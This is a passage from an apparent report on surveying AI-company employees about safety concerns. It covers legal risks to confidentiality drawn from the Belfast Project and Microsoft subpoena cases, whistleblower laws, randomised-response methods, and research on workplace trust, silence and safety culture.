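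None of the assessors appears to have published a survey of a company's staff. They have mostly examined models and documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of an Anthropic risk report. Its evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's replies to more than two dozen questions. The replies to FLI's questionnaire also came from the companies.

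The assessors could still run a survey. They meet staff every day, they don't decide anyone's pay, and they could learn which teams to ask about a particular decision. An employee might talk more freely to them than to a stranger from a campaign group. But the six assessors work in the same building as the staff, so they would soon know most of the people who came to them, and colleagues might notice who went.

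Publishing the results would be harder. William Saunders pointed out that confidential information at OpenAI can include any non-public fact about the company. If OpenAI applied that definition to an assessor's report, it could remove survey results such as the share of safety staff who fear retaliation. METR's early-2026 report offers a partial remedy. It states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. An assessor who made the same statement about a staff survey could at least warn readers when a company had withheld an important result.

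## When a promise of confidentiality fails

Companies can redact what an assessor in their offices writes, while a court may force outside researchers to hand over more than they meant to publish. The best-documented example comes from outside AI. Between 2001 and 2006 the Belfast Project, an oral history archive at Boston College, recorded former members of armed groups describing what they had done in the Troubles, the conflict in Northern Ireland. The college promised to keep each recording closed until the speaker died, but prosecutors began demanding the tapes in 2011, when many of the speakers were still alive.

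### What Boston College promised

The journalist Ed Moloney proposed and directed the project. Anthony McIntyre, a former member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), interviewed 26 people from the republican side. The archive also holds interviews with 14 members of Protestant paramilitary groups and one member of law enforcement. These details come from a 2012 appeals court opinion, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2012) attached to a letter in another case.

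The project replaced names with codes, and only Moloney and the librarian, Robert O'Neill, could see the key. Its leaders had planned to keep copies in Belfast too, but decided that only the United States was safe.

They took less care over the promise. Before the project began, O'Neill warned Moloney that he couldn't guarantee the college could refuse a court order. Moloney's agreement with the college therefore required a contract that protected each interviewee "to the extent American law allows". The forms that interviewees signed left those words out. They restricted access until the speaker's death and included the words "the ultimate power of release shall rest with me". No lawyers vetted the forms, according to Library Journal's *Boston College Oral History Project Faces Ongoing Legal Issues*.

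A college spokesman later told The Boston Pilot that the court records vindicated the college, because it had warned Moloney, the project's director, about the limits of confidentiality. But the college did not give that warning to the interviewees, who might go to prison, and its own librarian signed the forms that omitted it.

### The subpoenas and the courts

The secrecy had weakened before any court was involved. In 2010 Moloney published a book based on the tapes of two interviewees who had died, Brendan Hughes and David Ervine. News reports then revealed that a living interviewee, Dolours Price, had admitted a part in the murder and disappearance of four people. One was Jean McConville, a Belfast mother of ten whom the IRA killed in 1972.

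In May 2011 American prosecutors, acting for the British authorities under a treaty, subpoenaed the Hughes and Price interviews. In August they demanded anything about McConville in 176 other interviews. The college handed over the Hughes material, since the promise to him had ended with his death, and asked a judge to cancel the other demands. The judge refused, read the interviews in private and ordered the college to release the Price tapes and parts of the others. The college appealed against the order covering the other interviews but not the one covering Price's, so Moloney and McIntyre had to continue fighting the release of her tapes without the college.

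They lost their appeal in July 2012. The Supreme Court had decided in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that reporters can't refuse to testify before a grand jury to protect a source, and the appeals court saw no reason to treat researchers better. It called the trouble "clearly avoidable" but said that a properly worded form would not have stopped the subpoenas. Rosing (2014), in *Who's Quashing Who?*, found the outcome unsurprising but criticised the court's thin analysis of whether scholars have any privilege. Ten weeks after the ruling, the Justice Department cited it in arguing that the reporter James Risen had to name a source.

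The college's own appeal was more successful. In 2013 the same court ruled that only 11 of the remaining interviews were relevant and that the lower court had wrongly ordered the release of 74 others, according to RCFP's *Court of Appeals says Boston College must release 11 confidential interviews*. The interviewees' confidentiality therefore depended partly on which orders the college chose to contest.

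### What happened to the people on the tapes

Fox News reported that police in Northern Ireland questioned Gerry Adams, the leader of the republican party Sinn Féin, for four days in 2014 and released him without charge. That week Boston College offered to return the tapes to any interviewee who asked and to keep no copies (WBUR, *Boston College Offers To Return Belfast Tapes*, 2014), but police already had the ones they had gone to court to get.

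Prosecutors charged another interviewee, Ivor Bell, with soliciting McConville's murder. The archive identified the speaker on his tapes only as "Z". But Z mentioned a divorce, a brother called Billy, a spell in prison with Adams and an arrest on allegations that the accuser later withdrew, and he called himself Ivor several times. In *R v Ivor Bell*, the judge, O'Hara (2019), called the evidence that Z was Bell overwhelming. Replacing his name with a code left these details on the recording, and free-text survey answers can identify respondents in the same way.

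O'Hara ruled the tapes inadmissible after the jury had heard extracts, because the "false guarantee" might well have made the confession unreliable. A man who believed that nobody would hear him until he was dead could tell the truth freely, but he could also lie, exaggerate and settle scores. McIntyre shared Bell's hostility to Adams and had encouraged him, and the committee meant to supervise the interviews was never set up. The prosecution offered no further evidence and the jury acquitted Bell, according to the Public Prosecution Service's *PPS statement regarding the acquittal of Ivor Bell*.

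Anonymity doesn't guarantee honesty. An employee who can't be traced can report a cancelled safety test without fear, but can also invent one to hurt a manager. A few false answers have little effect on a survey's percentages, since one in 100 changes a result by a single point. But one invented story in an anonymous comment box can mislead readers if nothing corroborates it.

McIntyre had also recorded his own memories for the archive. In April 2024, thirteen years after the first subpoena, judges in Belfast ordered the release of those tapes to police, who were investigating offences including a 1976 bomb explosion (BBC's *Boston College*).

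### When a company asks for the notes

A researcher who interviews AI staff is more likely to face a demand for records from a company's lawyers than from police investigating a murder, and American courts have treated the two kinds of demand differently. In 1998 Microsoft, which was defending an antitrust case, subpoenaed the notes, tapes and transcripts of two business professors, Michael Cusumano of MIT and David Yoffie of Harvard. They had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees of Netscape, Microsoft's rival, for a book.

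The appeals court refused Microsoft's demand for the professors' interview material. Judge Selya (1998), in *In Re*, weighed Microsoft's need for the material against the harm of disclosure, and reasoned that if scholars' notes could be freely subpoenaed, their sources would stop confiding in them. Microsoft could have questioned the Netscape staff directly. The professors won even though their promise of confidentiality was modest. A Netscape official had sat in on the interviews, and interviewees had been promised little more than a chance to check their quotes.

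The lower court could still order the release of particular items if Microsoft showed a specific need for them. A company's complaint can also become a criminal matter, because stealing trade secrets is a federal crime in the United States. If prosecutors believed that a survey response contained stolen secrets, the Belfast ruling would be the closer precedent.

Companies do subpoena their critics. Relying on public reports, AIWI lists OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics among its examples of how the company deters disclosure. An organisation that collects insiders' views should expect a lawyer to ask for its files one day.

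### Promise only what will survive a court order

Researchers should promise only what they can still deliver after a judge has ruled against them. "We will never reveal your answers" is too strong a promise, since a court can order the researcher to reveal them. Researchers can say "We do not know who you are, and here is everything we store" if it is true, because a court can't make them hand over identities they don't have. An interviewer who does know names can promise to resist a subpoena up to a point stated in advance and to tell the interviewee if one arrives.

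In 1993 a federal judge jailed Rik Scarce, a doctoral candidate, for five months because he refused to testify about interviews with an animal rights activist, according to AJR. But respondents can't expect researchers to go to jail to protect them.

Following this rule can reduce participation. O'Neill told the court it was doubtful that any paramilitary would have taken part without assurances of confidentiality. McIntyre swore that neither he nor his interviewees would have taken part had they expected disclosure in their lifetimes. With an honest consent form, there might have been no archive. The loss should be smaller for AI staff, because most have no crime to hide, but some who would answer a survey that promised total secrecy will decline one that mentions courts, as they are entitled to do.

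Storing the data abroad is weak protection. The Belfast tapes were kept in Boston partly to put them out of reach of the British authorities, who still obtained recordings through a treaty between the UK and the US.

### Could an answer breach a contract?

Respondents may break an agreement with their employer by answering at all, which is a more common risk than a court order.

Whether answering a survey could breach a respondent's agreement with the company depends on the question. An answer to "How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe?" is an opinion about the world and reveals almost nothing about the company. An answer to "Did a manager shorten a safety test this year?" reveals a non-public fact, and some AI companies' agreements define confidential information broadly enough to cover it, even if the respondent only ticks a box. A rating of trust in the leadership gives away no secret,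 but a low one might have breached a non-disparagement agreement of the kind OpenAI used until 2024.

A company would have to know who answered before it could enforce any of this, and suing over a ticked box would look absurd. The realistic danger is that it would use the breach to justify a dismissal. Whistleblower laws can override a confidentiality agreement, but each lists the people to whom staff may speak:

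| Law | What staff may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI rules | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, or certain colleagues with power to investigate |
| California's general whistleblower law | A breach of any federal, state or local law | A government agency, or someone inside the company |
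| EU whistleblowing directive | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | An internal channel or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed US law) | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of the law | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company with authority over the matter |

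Universities and campaign groups aren't on any of these lists, so someone who tells AIWI about a cancelled test through its questionnaire is legally disclosing it to an outsider.

SB 53 (whistleblower section reproduced by FindLaw) is the most specific of the laws in force. It bars frontier developers from making contracts that prevent protected reports and from punishing staff who make them. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports and sends monthly updates to the people who make them.

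However, the law covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers. The catastrophe must also be a single incident, of certain listed kinds, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage (Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*). Other staff can rely on the state's general whistleblower law, but Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, describe it as protecting reports of law-breaking, so it would not protect someone who reports a danger that is still legal.

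The EU directive comes closest to covering a survey, because it sometimes protects people who disclose information publicly. They must normally have reported to an authority first and received no adequate response, unless they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or that reporting to an authority would fail or bring retaliation. But an answer that a researcher keeps private and reports only as part of a percentage is not a public disclosure, and ordinary questions about trust don't concern breaches of EU law.

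The proposed American act would be broader than SB 53 because it has no threshold of 50 casualties. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The amendment extends to contractors. Congress had passed neither the act nor the amendment by late August.

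Researchers can't give survey respondents legal protection, but they can tell them so before the survey starts. They can also end the survey with contact details for the state hotline or the secure reporting tool that the EU launched for AI insiders in late 2025, so that anyone with a real warning can repeat it through a legally recognised channel.

### A legal letter and two disputes over dismissals

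Only one legal threat to the organisers of insider surveys is publicly known. An AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its 2025 campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, not over the anonymous survey. Koch told Transformer that AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the launch, and that AIWI was comfortable with its own legal position, but did not name the company, so reporters couldn't ask for its reasons. It may have objected to an outside group contacting its staff about internal procedures, as many employers would.

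A letter like this is a lawyer's demand, not a ruling. AIWI went on to run its 2026 survey, though a smaller group or a cautious university might have stopped.

The dismissals at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 are more directly relevant to respondents, because they concerned what staff may tell outsiders. The company said that Balesni, Korbak and Wang had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three replied that they had never dealt with outside parties beyond the mandates of their jobs. Their accounts differ in detail, according to Koch and two co-writers. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face hack. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted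 him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

Koch and the co-writers are campaigners who side with the researchers, and they quote OpenAI's explanation from press reports. They say OpenAI has published no further evidence, though a company might have good reasons not to publish details of a leak. The researchers also have an interest in describing their own conduct favourably.

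In a similar case earlier that year, in January, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who in the previous weeks had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

If people whose jobs included talking to evaluators could lose those jobs in a dispute over what they had shared, an engineer without that role has less defence for describing a safety test to a survey team. SB 53 would not help, because neither survey teams nor outside evaluators are on its list of people to whom employees can make protected disclosures.

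### How often do whistleblowers suffer for it?

Survey respondents fear retaliation much as whistleblowers do, and there is some evidence on how well founded that fear is among whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a dataset Beri compiled of 30 cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries. Only four of the whistleblowers (13 per cent) sought anonymity. The sources confirm retaliation in 17 cases (57 per cent), most often harassment or unjust dismissal, and the total would be 20 (67 per cent) if it also happened in the three unclear cases.

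Beri drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and by the Government Accountability Project, an American support organisation. Someone who stays anonymous rarely becomes notable, so Beri and Baker think the 13 per cent is probably too low for whistleblowers in general. The retaliation figure may be too high, because a dismissal or a death threat makes a case more likely to reach the lists. The lists largely omit people who reported a problem and saw it quietly fixed, as well as people who never spoke up.

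AIWI's own collection shows how much the selection method matters. Of its 22 cases, 16 (73 per cent) are anonymous. AIWI searched for recent disclosures to journalists about AI and large technology companies, so it found people whom a list of famous names leaves out. Neither this percentage nor one based on such a list measures how often staff at frontier companies choose anonymity.

In the dataset, all four people who sought anonymity received it at first, but two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Four cases are too few to estimate how often anonymity fails. Both women had also leaked government secrets, which prompts a far more determined search than a survey answer would.

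People feared retaliation in at least 43 per cent of cases and doubted that anyone would act on their report in at least 40 per cent. They all spoke up anyway, and both figures could well be higher among those who kept quiet.

### Consent, minimisation and deletion

Given these risks, researchers owe respondents three things before the survey begins, the first of which is informed consent. Staff need to know who will hold their answers, what a court could obtain, that answering may breach their contract and that whistleblower laws probably won't protect them. If the survey is anonymous, they also need to know that they can't withdraw later, because nobody will be able to tell which answers are theirs.

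Asking for a signature would defeat the purpose of an anonymous survey, because the signed consent form might be the only document that links a person to the study. American research rules let ethics boards waive the signature for that reason, and participants can instead consent by pressing a button after reading the terms.

Data minimisation means collecting only the data that the analysis needs. European data protection law requires this when the data can identify someone, and the law probably applies to AIWI, whose host is a German association. Collecting fewer job details also leaves fewer small groups in which one person stands out. Researchers can test each question by asking whether they would be content for a company's lawyer to see the answer.

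Researchers have to set a schedule for deleting data at the start of a project. While an American court was still deciding what to do with the Belfast interviews, the project's researchers called for the archive to be closed and the tapes returned or shredded (Times Higher Education's *If trust is lost, future promises naught but troubles for research*). By then it was too late, because destroying evidence to frustrate an investigation is a crime. A team that routinely deletes contact details a month after each interview, as its protocol says, avoids the legal problem it would face if it deleted them on the day a subpoena looked likely.

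American health researchers can get stronger protection from federal certificates of confidentiality, which let them refuse to identify participants even in court. The certificates are mainly for studies of subjects such as drug use and mental illness, so a survey of AI staff would be an awkward fit, but lawmakers could extend the idea to such surveys.

### When a respondent describes an imminent danger

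Suppose an anonymous employee writes in a survey's comment box that the company will release a model on Friday even though a test showed that it helps novices make a pathogen. The researchers can't ask a follow-up question, so they can't tell whether the writer is an engineer who saw the result, a colleague who misheard a conversation or an impostor. If they pass the comment on, the company may identify the writer from the handful of people who saw the test, but if they do nothing and the claim is true, people may die.

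Absolute confidentiality is hard to defend here. The Supreme Court said in *Branzburg* that agreements to conceal information about crimes had "very little to recommend them", and Jean McConville's family waited three decades to learn where her body was while people who knew kept silent. But breaking a promise in an emergency would repeat Boston College's mistake of guaranteeing something it didn't deliver, so the promise itself has to include an exception for emergencies.

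To make a workable promise of confidentiality, researchers can tell respondents at the start that they will pass on a credible report of imminent danger to life, without any detail that could identify the writer, and say who will receive it. The team should decide beforehand who judges credibility, preferably a lawyer or security specialist with no stake in the survey. In a confidential interview, the researcher can do better by asking the person for permission and helping them contact the authorities themselves. An anonymous survey could print a hotline number beside the comment box, or leave out the comment box.

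Any exception to confidentiality will deter some people from responding, possibly including those with an urgent warning. That seems acceptable, because a survey whose results appear months later is a poor way to raise an alarm.

### What companies may reasonably protect

Companies sometimes object for legitimate reasons. Rivals and foreign governments want to steal models, and an accurate survey could help them. If 60 per cent of one company's technical staff said that access to its most capable model was poorly controlled, thieves would learn which company to target first. Transformer describes executives' fear that staff could release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. A company also has a legitimate interest in finding an employee who has leaked its source code.

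Bullock and Arnold argue that a secure government hotline would serve both sides, because companies would know that officials were handling sensitive reports properly and the risk of leaks to competitors would fall. A survey can't offer the same assurance, since its results are meant to be published. It can avoid most of the conflict by asking about conduct rather than technology. An answer about whether managers listened to a concern wouldn't help a thief, but a description of how a safeguard works might. Publishing the questionnaire would let a company's lawyers see that it asks for no secrets. If a result reveals a security weakness, the researchers can tell the company and wait for a repair before publishing, as people who find software flaws commonly do.

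### Randomised response

Researchers can also design a question so that a seized answer proves little about the person who gave it. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed this method, called randomised response, in 1965.

Suppose the sensitive statement is "I have kept a safety concern to myself for fear of retaliation" and its opposite is "I have not kept a safety concern to myself for fear of retaliation". Before answering, each respondent tosses two coins in private. If both land heads, which happens a quarter of the time, they say whether the opposite is true of them. Otherwise, they say whether the sensitive statement is true of them. They record only "yes" or "no", not how the coins fell. A "yes" may therefore come from someone who kept a concern to themselves, or from someone who didn't and tossed two heads.

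The researcher can't interpret any single answer but can still estimate the total. Let *p* be the probability of facing the sensitive statement and *t* the share of people for whom it is true. Then:

**share saying yes = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *t*)**

Solving for *t* gives:

**estimate of *t* = (share saying yes − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1)**

If *p* is 0.75 and the true share is 30 per cent, we expect 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 40 per cent of respondents to say yes. The formula then gives (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.30, the true share.

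The coins add noise, so the estimate is less precise. Its standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, is the standard error of the "yes" share divided by 2*p* − 1. With 100 respondents, that is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) / 0.5, or about 9.8 percentage points. A direct question would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. The randomised version would need about 457 people to match that.

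Researchers can buy more privacy with a lower *p*, but it soon becomes expensive. For a true share of 30 per cent and 100 respondents:

| Chance of facing the sensitive statement | Standard error | Chance that someone who said yes really kept quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (direct question) | 4.6 points | 100% |
| 90% | 5.9 points | 79% |
| 75% | 9.8 points | 56% |
| 60% | 24.9 points | 39% |

The last column shows that a deniable answer can still be informative. At 75 per cent, a company that obtained a named employee's "yes" would raise its estimate of the probability that the person had kept quiet from 30 to 56 per cent. That wouldn't prove anything in court, but a suspicious manager might not need proof. Each further "yes" to the same question, with new coin tosses, triples the odds that the person kept quiet, so a survey should ask each person only once.

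The extra noise from randomising is worth accepting when people would otherwise lie. Suppose a third of the silent staff deny their silence when asked directly. The direct question then gives about 20 per cent instead of the true 30, and a larger sample only makes the wrong answer more precise. With 1,000 respondents, the randomised version has a standard error of about 3.1 points around the right answer, provided that people follow the instructions, which some won't. A respondent who distrusts the exercise may say "no" whatever the coins show, which lowers the estimate and can even make it negative.

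Respondents also have to do the tossing themselves. If the survey software picks the statement, its log may record which one each person saw, which would remove the deniability. The method also doesn't hide who took part or disguise the job details and comments that accompany an answer. Its greatest drawback for surveys of AI staff is that it needs many respondents. With 40, a plausible total for a small outside survey, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, so an estimate of 30 per cent could easily come from a true share of 10 or 50. A frontier company with thousands of staff could use the method comfortably, and its employees have the most reason to want it.

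## How trust at work is measured

Randomised response can protect people who answer a sensitive question about trust, but the question also has to be specific. "Do you trust your company?" is too vague, because an employee might be thinking of any of four beliefs: that the leaders are competent, that they mean well, that the channel for reporting concerns works, or that speaking up is safe.

### Four beliefs, one average

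Suppose two engineers at the same company rate four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Belief | Statement | Engineer A | Engineer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders are competent | "Our leaders understand the risks of the models we build" | 7 | 7 |
| Leaders mean well | "Our leaders would delay a profitable release to protect the public" | 6 | 3 |
| The reporting channel works | "If I filed a safety report, someone would investigate it properly" | 2 | 6 |
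| Speaking up is safe | "I could criticise a release decision without harming my career" | 5 | 4 |

Suppose two engineers have the same average trust score of 5. Engineer A admires the executives but once filed a report and never heard back. Engineer B knows that the people who handle reports are thorough but thinks the executives care most about beating rivals. The company could win A's trust by adding staff to the reporting channel, but that would do nothing for B. Publishing only the average would hide both problems.

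The last two beliefs are easy to confuse, but a company can protect everyone who files a report and ignore the reports, or act on every report and quietly sideline the people who filed them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists the two separately among the components of safety culture, as the environment for raising concerns and the prevention of perceptions of retaliation.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

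*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the most useful account of the first two beliefs. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. By this definition, predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes people for reporting bad news is predictable, but employees won't trust that boss with bad news. Cooperation is not enough either, because people cooperate with colleagues they distrust when a rule or a powerful manager protects them.

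In the model, how far we trust someone depends on three judgements about them:

- **Ability** means skill in a particular area. A researcher may trust an executive to run a training programme but not to interpret a biosecurity test.
- **Benevolence** means wanting to do good to the person who is trusting, apart from any profit motive.
- **Integrity** means keeping to principles that the person who is trusting finds acceptable. When Koch and his co-writers complained that OpenAI's actions contradict its words, they were questioning its integrity, not its ability.

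Measures of benevolence need adapting for AI companies, because an executive can be generous to staff and careless about everyone else. The statement about delaying a release therefore concerns the public, and a full survey would also cover staff.

People also differ in how readily they trust others in general. Mayer and colleagues called this propensity to trust and expected it to matter most before someone has evidence about the other person. They expected integrity to count most early in a relationship, when people rely on reputation, and benevolence to count more as people see how the other person treats them. They based these patterns on earlier research and did not test them in the article. If they are right, a high score from a workforce that mostly joined in the past two years would reflect the leaders' reputation and the kind of people who apply more than anything the leaders have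 done for staff.

The 1995 model concerns one person's trust in another, whereas a company's leadership is a group that most employees rarely meet. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, applied the model to top management in a 14-month field study. During nine of those months, a new appraisal system that employees found more acceptable raised their trust in top management, and the model's three judgements accounted for the link. An AI company could use the same design to test whether a new reporting channel had changed employees' trust, by asking the same questions before and after.

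### Edmondson's seven questions

Psychological safety is the standard measure of the fourth belief. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, studied an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. Of the 496 people in 53 teams who received the survey, 427 people in 51 teams completed it. They rated seven statements from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Three of the statements describe an unsafe team:

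- mistakes are often held against you
- people sometimes reject others for being different
- it is difficult to ask for help

The other four describe a safe one:

- members can bring up problems and tough issues
- it is safe to take a risk
- nobody would deliberately undermine your efforts
- your skills and talents are valued and used

Researchers reverse the scores for the three negative statements by subtracting them from 8, so that a high number always means a safer team. Someone who rated the negative statements 2, 2 and 3 would have reversed scores of 6, 6 and 5. If they rated the four positive statements 6, 5, 6 and 6, their average would be 5.7. The average across Edmondson's teams was 5.25.

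Edmondson found that people in safer teams were more likely to ask for feedback, discuss errors and try new things. Across the 51 teams, the correlation between safety and this "learning behaviour" was 0.80. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. It fell to 0.60 when managers outside the team rated the learning behaviour. The lower figure is the better estimate, because people who feel good about their team may rate everything about it highly. Teams that showed more learning behaviour also got better performance ratings from the people who received their work.

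According to Edmondson, the study's main weaknesses were that all the teams belonged to one company and that a one-time survey could not show whether safety caused learning. Safety and learning may reinforce each other, since a team that discusses an error without punishing anyone gives its members a reason to feel safe.

In Edmondson's study, team membership accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in individual psychological safety scores, compared with 3 per cent of the variation in answers about personal motivation, so a company-wide average can hide one frightened team among many relaxed ones. To find that team, researchers need to know which team each respondent belongs to, and in a small AI safety team that may be enough to identify someone. Edmondson coded the forms by team rather than by person, and most respondents sealed theirs in envelopes, which company staff collected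 and posted.

All seven statements are about "this team", so the scale does not measure whether it is safe to challenge an executive or talk to an outside evaluator. A researcher could score 7 on every question and tell six close colleagues that a test was too short, but still be afraid to tell anyone with the authority to lengthen it.

### Why people keep quiet

Morrison and Milliken's *Organizational silence* (2000) explains how silence can become normal across a whole organisation. *Sounds of Silence*, their shorter version of the article, attributes this to managers. Many fear criticism, especially from subordinates, and many hold unspoken beliefs that employees are selfish, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. Such managers centralise decisions, ask for little feedback and dismiss what they hear. Employees compare experiences, conclude that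 speaking up is dangerous or pointless, and withdraw, which reinforces the managers' low opinion of them.

Employees can also overestimate the danger. If a critic misses a promotion soon after objecting to something, colleagues may assume the objection was the reason and spread the story. Staff at OpenAI had at least as much reason to draw such a conclusion from the dismissals of Balesni, Korbak and Wang, whatever the company's real motive. A survey that finds widespread fear of retaliation measures what staff expect, which can differ from how often retaliation happens, although the expectation is enough to keep people quiet.

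In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85 per cent) had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. That is close to the 82 per cent in Movchan's poll of AI workers, so even if the poll is accurate, it is not evidence that AI workers are unusually silent.

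However, the two figures measure different things. Milliken and colleagues counted concerns of any kind, and the most common was the competence of a colleague or boss (37.5 per cent of interviewees). Only 20 per cent mentioned an ethical or fairness issue. The 85 per cent may also be too high for employees in general, because the interviewees were part-time MBA students who volunteered for a study about speaking up, with a chance to win a restaurant voucher.

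The reasons they gave are more useful than the total. Many gave several:

| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience or junior position | 32.5% |
| Being labelled a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| An organisation closed to upward communication | 30% |
| Damaging a working relationship | 27.5% |
| Speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
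| Harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive boss | 20% |

More people feared a bad reputation than formal punishment. Interviewees explained that a "troublemaker" loses colleagues' cooperation and then can't do the job well, and no anti-retaliation law covers that. One of AIWI's respondents likewise expected "subtle, indirect consequences". A survey that offers only dismissal and lost equity as reasons for silence would miss this fear.

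Twenty-six of the 34 interviewees who stayed silent about a problem had some evidence that colleagues knew about it and were keeping quiet too. Managers at their companies may have taken the silence for agreement.

### Do safety-culture scores predict accidents?

A trust score would matter more to outsiders if it predicted trouble. The best test of this comes from nuclear power, where regulators and the industry have counted errors and shutdowns for decades. For *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) had a list of personnel, including long-term contractors, from almost every operating plant in the United States. Surveyors of AI staff have no such list. The nuclear researchers picked about 100 people at random from each site in the summer of 2010 and emailed 6,333 in all. Forty-eight per cent responded, giving 2,876 usable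 responses from 63 sites.

The final questionnaire had 60 statements in nine groups, such as management commitment, willingness to raise concerns and questioning attitude. Morrow and colleagues averaged the scores for each site and compared them with its record that year and the next. A negative correlation means that sites with better scores had fewer problems:

| Site record | Same year (2010) | Following year (2011) |
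|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Concerns that staff reported to the regulator | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Human error rate | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Workplace accident rate | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

The significant correlations for the overall score ranged from −0.26 to −0.45. Squaring them shows that the score was associated with 7 to 21 per cent of the variation between sites, so most of the variation had other sources. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 63 sites. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the −0.37 in the first row runs from about −0.13 to −0.57.

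Chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern. The researchers compared the overall score with 11 records in each of two years, and 13 of the 22 correlations were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. Morrow and colleagues judged the links stronger and more consistent in the year of the survey than a year later. An early-warning measure should ideally correlate with the later records too, and those results are mixed. The overall score had seven significant correlations in the second year and six in the first, but the nine separate groups of questions had fewer links with several records in the second year.

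Morrow and colleagues summarise earlier research that found links of similar size in other industries, with average correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4 between safety scores and accidents or injuries. The main difficulty is working out which causes which. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, pooled earlier studies and found that injuries predicted an organisation's later safety scores better than the scores predicted injuries. Workers who have just seen a colleague hurt will give their employer a lower score. A survey of OpenAI staff after the Hugging Face hack could likewise reflect their reaction to that incident and be of little use for predicting the next one.

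Accident records can be incomplete. Probst and colleagues found that workplaces with a poorer safety climate also under-report accidents, according to *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress*. The worst sites may therefore look safer than they are, which would make the link between safety climate and accidents appear weaker than it is. Safety climate scores can also fail to track behaviour. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* reports that when researchers surveyed manufacturing workers at the start of a safety programme and a year later, the size of the change in scores did not necessarily match the change in behaviour.

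The nuclear result can't simply be applied to AI. There are only about half a dozen frontier companies, and with six data points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, roughly twice the size of the nuclear correlations. The companies also keep no common public record of errors. A company could run the test internally by comparing teams, using small, frequent events such as skipped approvals instead of rare disasters. The psychologist Dov Zohar did something similar at one manufacturer, where groups' safety scores predicted minor injuries over five months.

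### Benchmarks for speaking up

The nuclear survey is also the best available comparison for a survey of AI staff, because it used random selection and covered nearly a whole industry. Its average score for willingness to raise concerns was 5.81 out of 7, between "somewhat agree" and "agree".

The nuclear score dates from 2010 and comes from workers who can take concerns to a specialist regulator, so a lower score at an AI company would not by itself prove the company was at fault. An older, cruder benchmark is an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, which Morrison and Milliken cite. Only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

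### When the least trusting stay away

People need some trust to answer a survey about trust, so the thing being measured affects who replies. Statisticians call the missing answers "missing not at random."

Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 staff distrust its leaders. If 20 per cent of them answer a survey, along with 60 per cent of the other 700, then 60 of the 480 answers are distrustful, or 12.5 per cent. A year later 500 staff distrust the leaders, but only 5 per cent of them dare to answer, while 60 per cent of the rest still do. Now 25 of the 325 answers are distrustful, or about 8 per cent. Real distrust has risen by 20 percentage points, but measured distrust has fallen. The only visible warning is the drop in the response rate from 48 to 33 per cent.

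Even that warning is ambiguous. Two of the teams Edmondson invited returned no forms and blamed busy schedules, which may well have been true.

Several partial remedies exist:

- **Ask former staff.** They no longer have a job to lose, though some still hold shares or have signed agreements. People who leave are probably less happy than those who stay, so their answers may err in the opposite direction from those of current staff.
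- **Compare early and late answers.** An anonymous survey can do this by putting one link in the invitation and another in a reminder that goes to everybody. Researchers then know which wave an answer came from, but not who sent it.
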